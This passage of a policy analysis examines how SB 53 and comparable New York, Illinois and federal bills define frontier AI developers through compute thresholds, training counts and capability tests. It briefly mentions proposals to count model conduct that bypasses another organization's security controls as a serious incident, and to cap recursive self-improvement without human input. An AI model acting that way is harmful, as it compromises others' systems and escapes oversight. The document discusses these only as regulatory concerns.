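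A fixed threshold of 10^26 will also cover more companies over time. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, by the think tank Center for Data Innovation. The legal research group LawAI had warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments to the governor's working group, that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete.

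The argument for the lower figure is that it would again cover models that are highly capable despite modest compute, probably including many of Anthropic's own. It would not by itself settle how to count training after pre-training, because the same arguments about rollouts and inherited compute would come up for models a tenth as large. Developers of those models are less likely to have specialists who can work out the answer.

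### Changing the duties instead

OpenAI's August 2026 request would change what SB 53 requires but not how the law counts compute. The company asked for the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and for developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the definition of such incidents to include conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The company also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

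This would cover events like the Hugging Face break-in. But it would apply only to models that meet the definition of a frontier model, so it would not cover equally capable models below the threshold. It would also make the timing of the count more important. A developer that crosses 10^26 operations halfway through RL would need a running total to know when its monitoring duty began, unless the law applied from the start of any run intended to cross the threshold.

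California's November recommendations go further and would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Those standards would apply whether a company trained a model during or after pre-training, and regardless of whose model it was. The obvious objection is that small companies would have to follow rules written for much larger ones. The Legislature did anticipate some expansion. It found that additional legislation may be needed if models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, come to pose significant catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's copy of the Act.

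California's governor also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. SB 53's compute total would be a poor basis for such a cap because it leaves out the compute AI agents use for research.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the Legislature from January to implement the recommendations, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Legislators may therefore receive the Department of Technology's advice on definitions just as they start considering a much broader law. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also calls for better model evaluations and for the government to receive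 enough information about serious incidents, but a more precise compute count would not achieve either of these.

### Defining the frontier by capability

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants to replace the fixed compute threshold with a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. It proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to write the definition in consultation with industry and update it regularly. The think tank argues that the present threshold burdens developers of harmless models and misses dangerous models that took little compute to train.

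Under this approach, nobody would have to decide which operations count as RL. If RL made a model much better at finding software vulnerabilities, tests would detect the improvement whether the training took 10^23 operations or 10^26. A student model that acquired dangerous skills from its teacher through distillation would also qualify, even if its own training used little compute.

Under a capability test, a company could learn whether the law covered it only after training the model, too late for duties meant to apply during training. The result would also depend on how hard the testers tried. A model might fail a hacking test because the testers gave it poor tools, and a developer that wanted to avoid regulation would have little incentive to find better ones. Predicting capabilities from smaller models could give earlier warning, but the company would again be estimating whether the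 law applied to it.

A law can use both compute and capability to decide which models it covers. The European Union lets a developer rebut the presumption that a model above its compute threshold is among the most capable. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the European Commission can also amend its thresholds without new legislation, while California's law requires only a yearly reassessment. If California combined compute and capability, it would need a way to add capable models below the threshold as well as to release weaker ones above it. A right to rebut the presumption would not address the Claude models that McCandlish described.

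### New York, Illinois and the federal bills

New York's RAISE Act originally differed from SB 53 in two ways that affected the count. It applied only if the computing cost more than $100 million, and it covered distilled models. The March 2026 amendments removed both provisions and adopted California's language. The distillation provision could have covered a student model trained with only a few percent of the threshold compute if its teacher was a frontier model. Whether the law covers such a student now depends on how New York counts the student's own training.

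Illinois's SB 315 also matches California's definition, according to the Center for Data Innovation, as does the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the House of Representatives. But courts in different states can interpret the same words differently. If a New York court ruled first that discarded rollouts don't count, California courts could be persuaded by the ruling but wouldn't have to follow it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, defends their emphasis on transparency on the grounds that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That pace of change also creates problems for a definition tied to one number.

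The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, keeps the 10^26 threshold but words the definition of a developer differently. Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or started training, a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications". California's definition is instead based on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use".

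That difference could affect whether a company that builds on someone else's model counts as a frontier developer. In the earlier example, where A does 8 × 10^25 operations and B adds 6 × 10^25, the California wording favors treating neither as a frontier developer. B could more easily qualify under the federal wording, because it trained a frontier model and the bill doesn't expressly limit the computing to B's own. B could still argue that "using" refers to the computing it used itself. The federal definition also lacks the words "intends to use", which makes it less clear when a company becomes a frontier developer during a long training run. However, "initiated the training of" suggests that a company can become one before its model crosses the threshold.

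The FRONTIER Act assigns its heavier duties according to a company's revenue and spending. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a large tier for companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in certain expenditures, and a very large tier that raises those thresholds to $5 billion and $10 billion. Accountants can verify spending more easily than outsiders can verify a count of computing operations. If the expenditures include all computing for AI development, a dollar spent on discarded rollouts counts the same as one spent on pre-training. But spending also depends on chip prices and salaries, which are poor measures of a model's abilities.

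LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23. Trahan released a revised version in November, and two competing proposals followed. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let a federal agency set limits on growth in capabilities or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Those inputs could include the computing used for rollouts, synthetic data and automated research, so a regulator could limit work that California does not count.

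None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so companies might have to keep separate totals for California and the federal government. A federal definition could still influence California's, because Section 22757.14 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition that Congress or a federal agency adopts, as far as this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its July wording, the department would have to consider recommending that California drop the phrase "the person has used", which is the strongest textual reason for not counting another company's compute toward a start-up's total.
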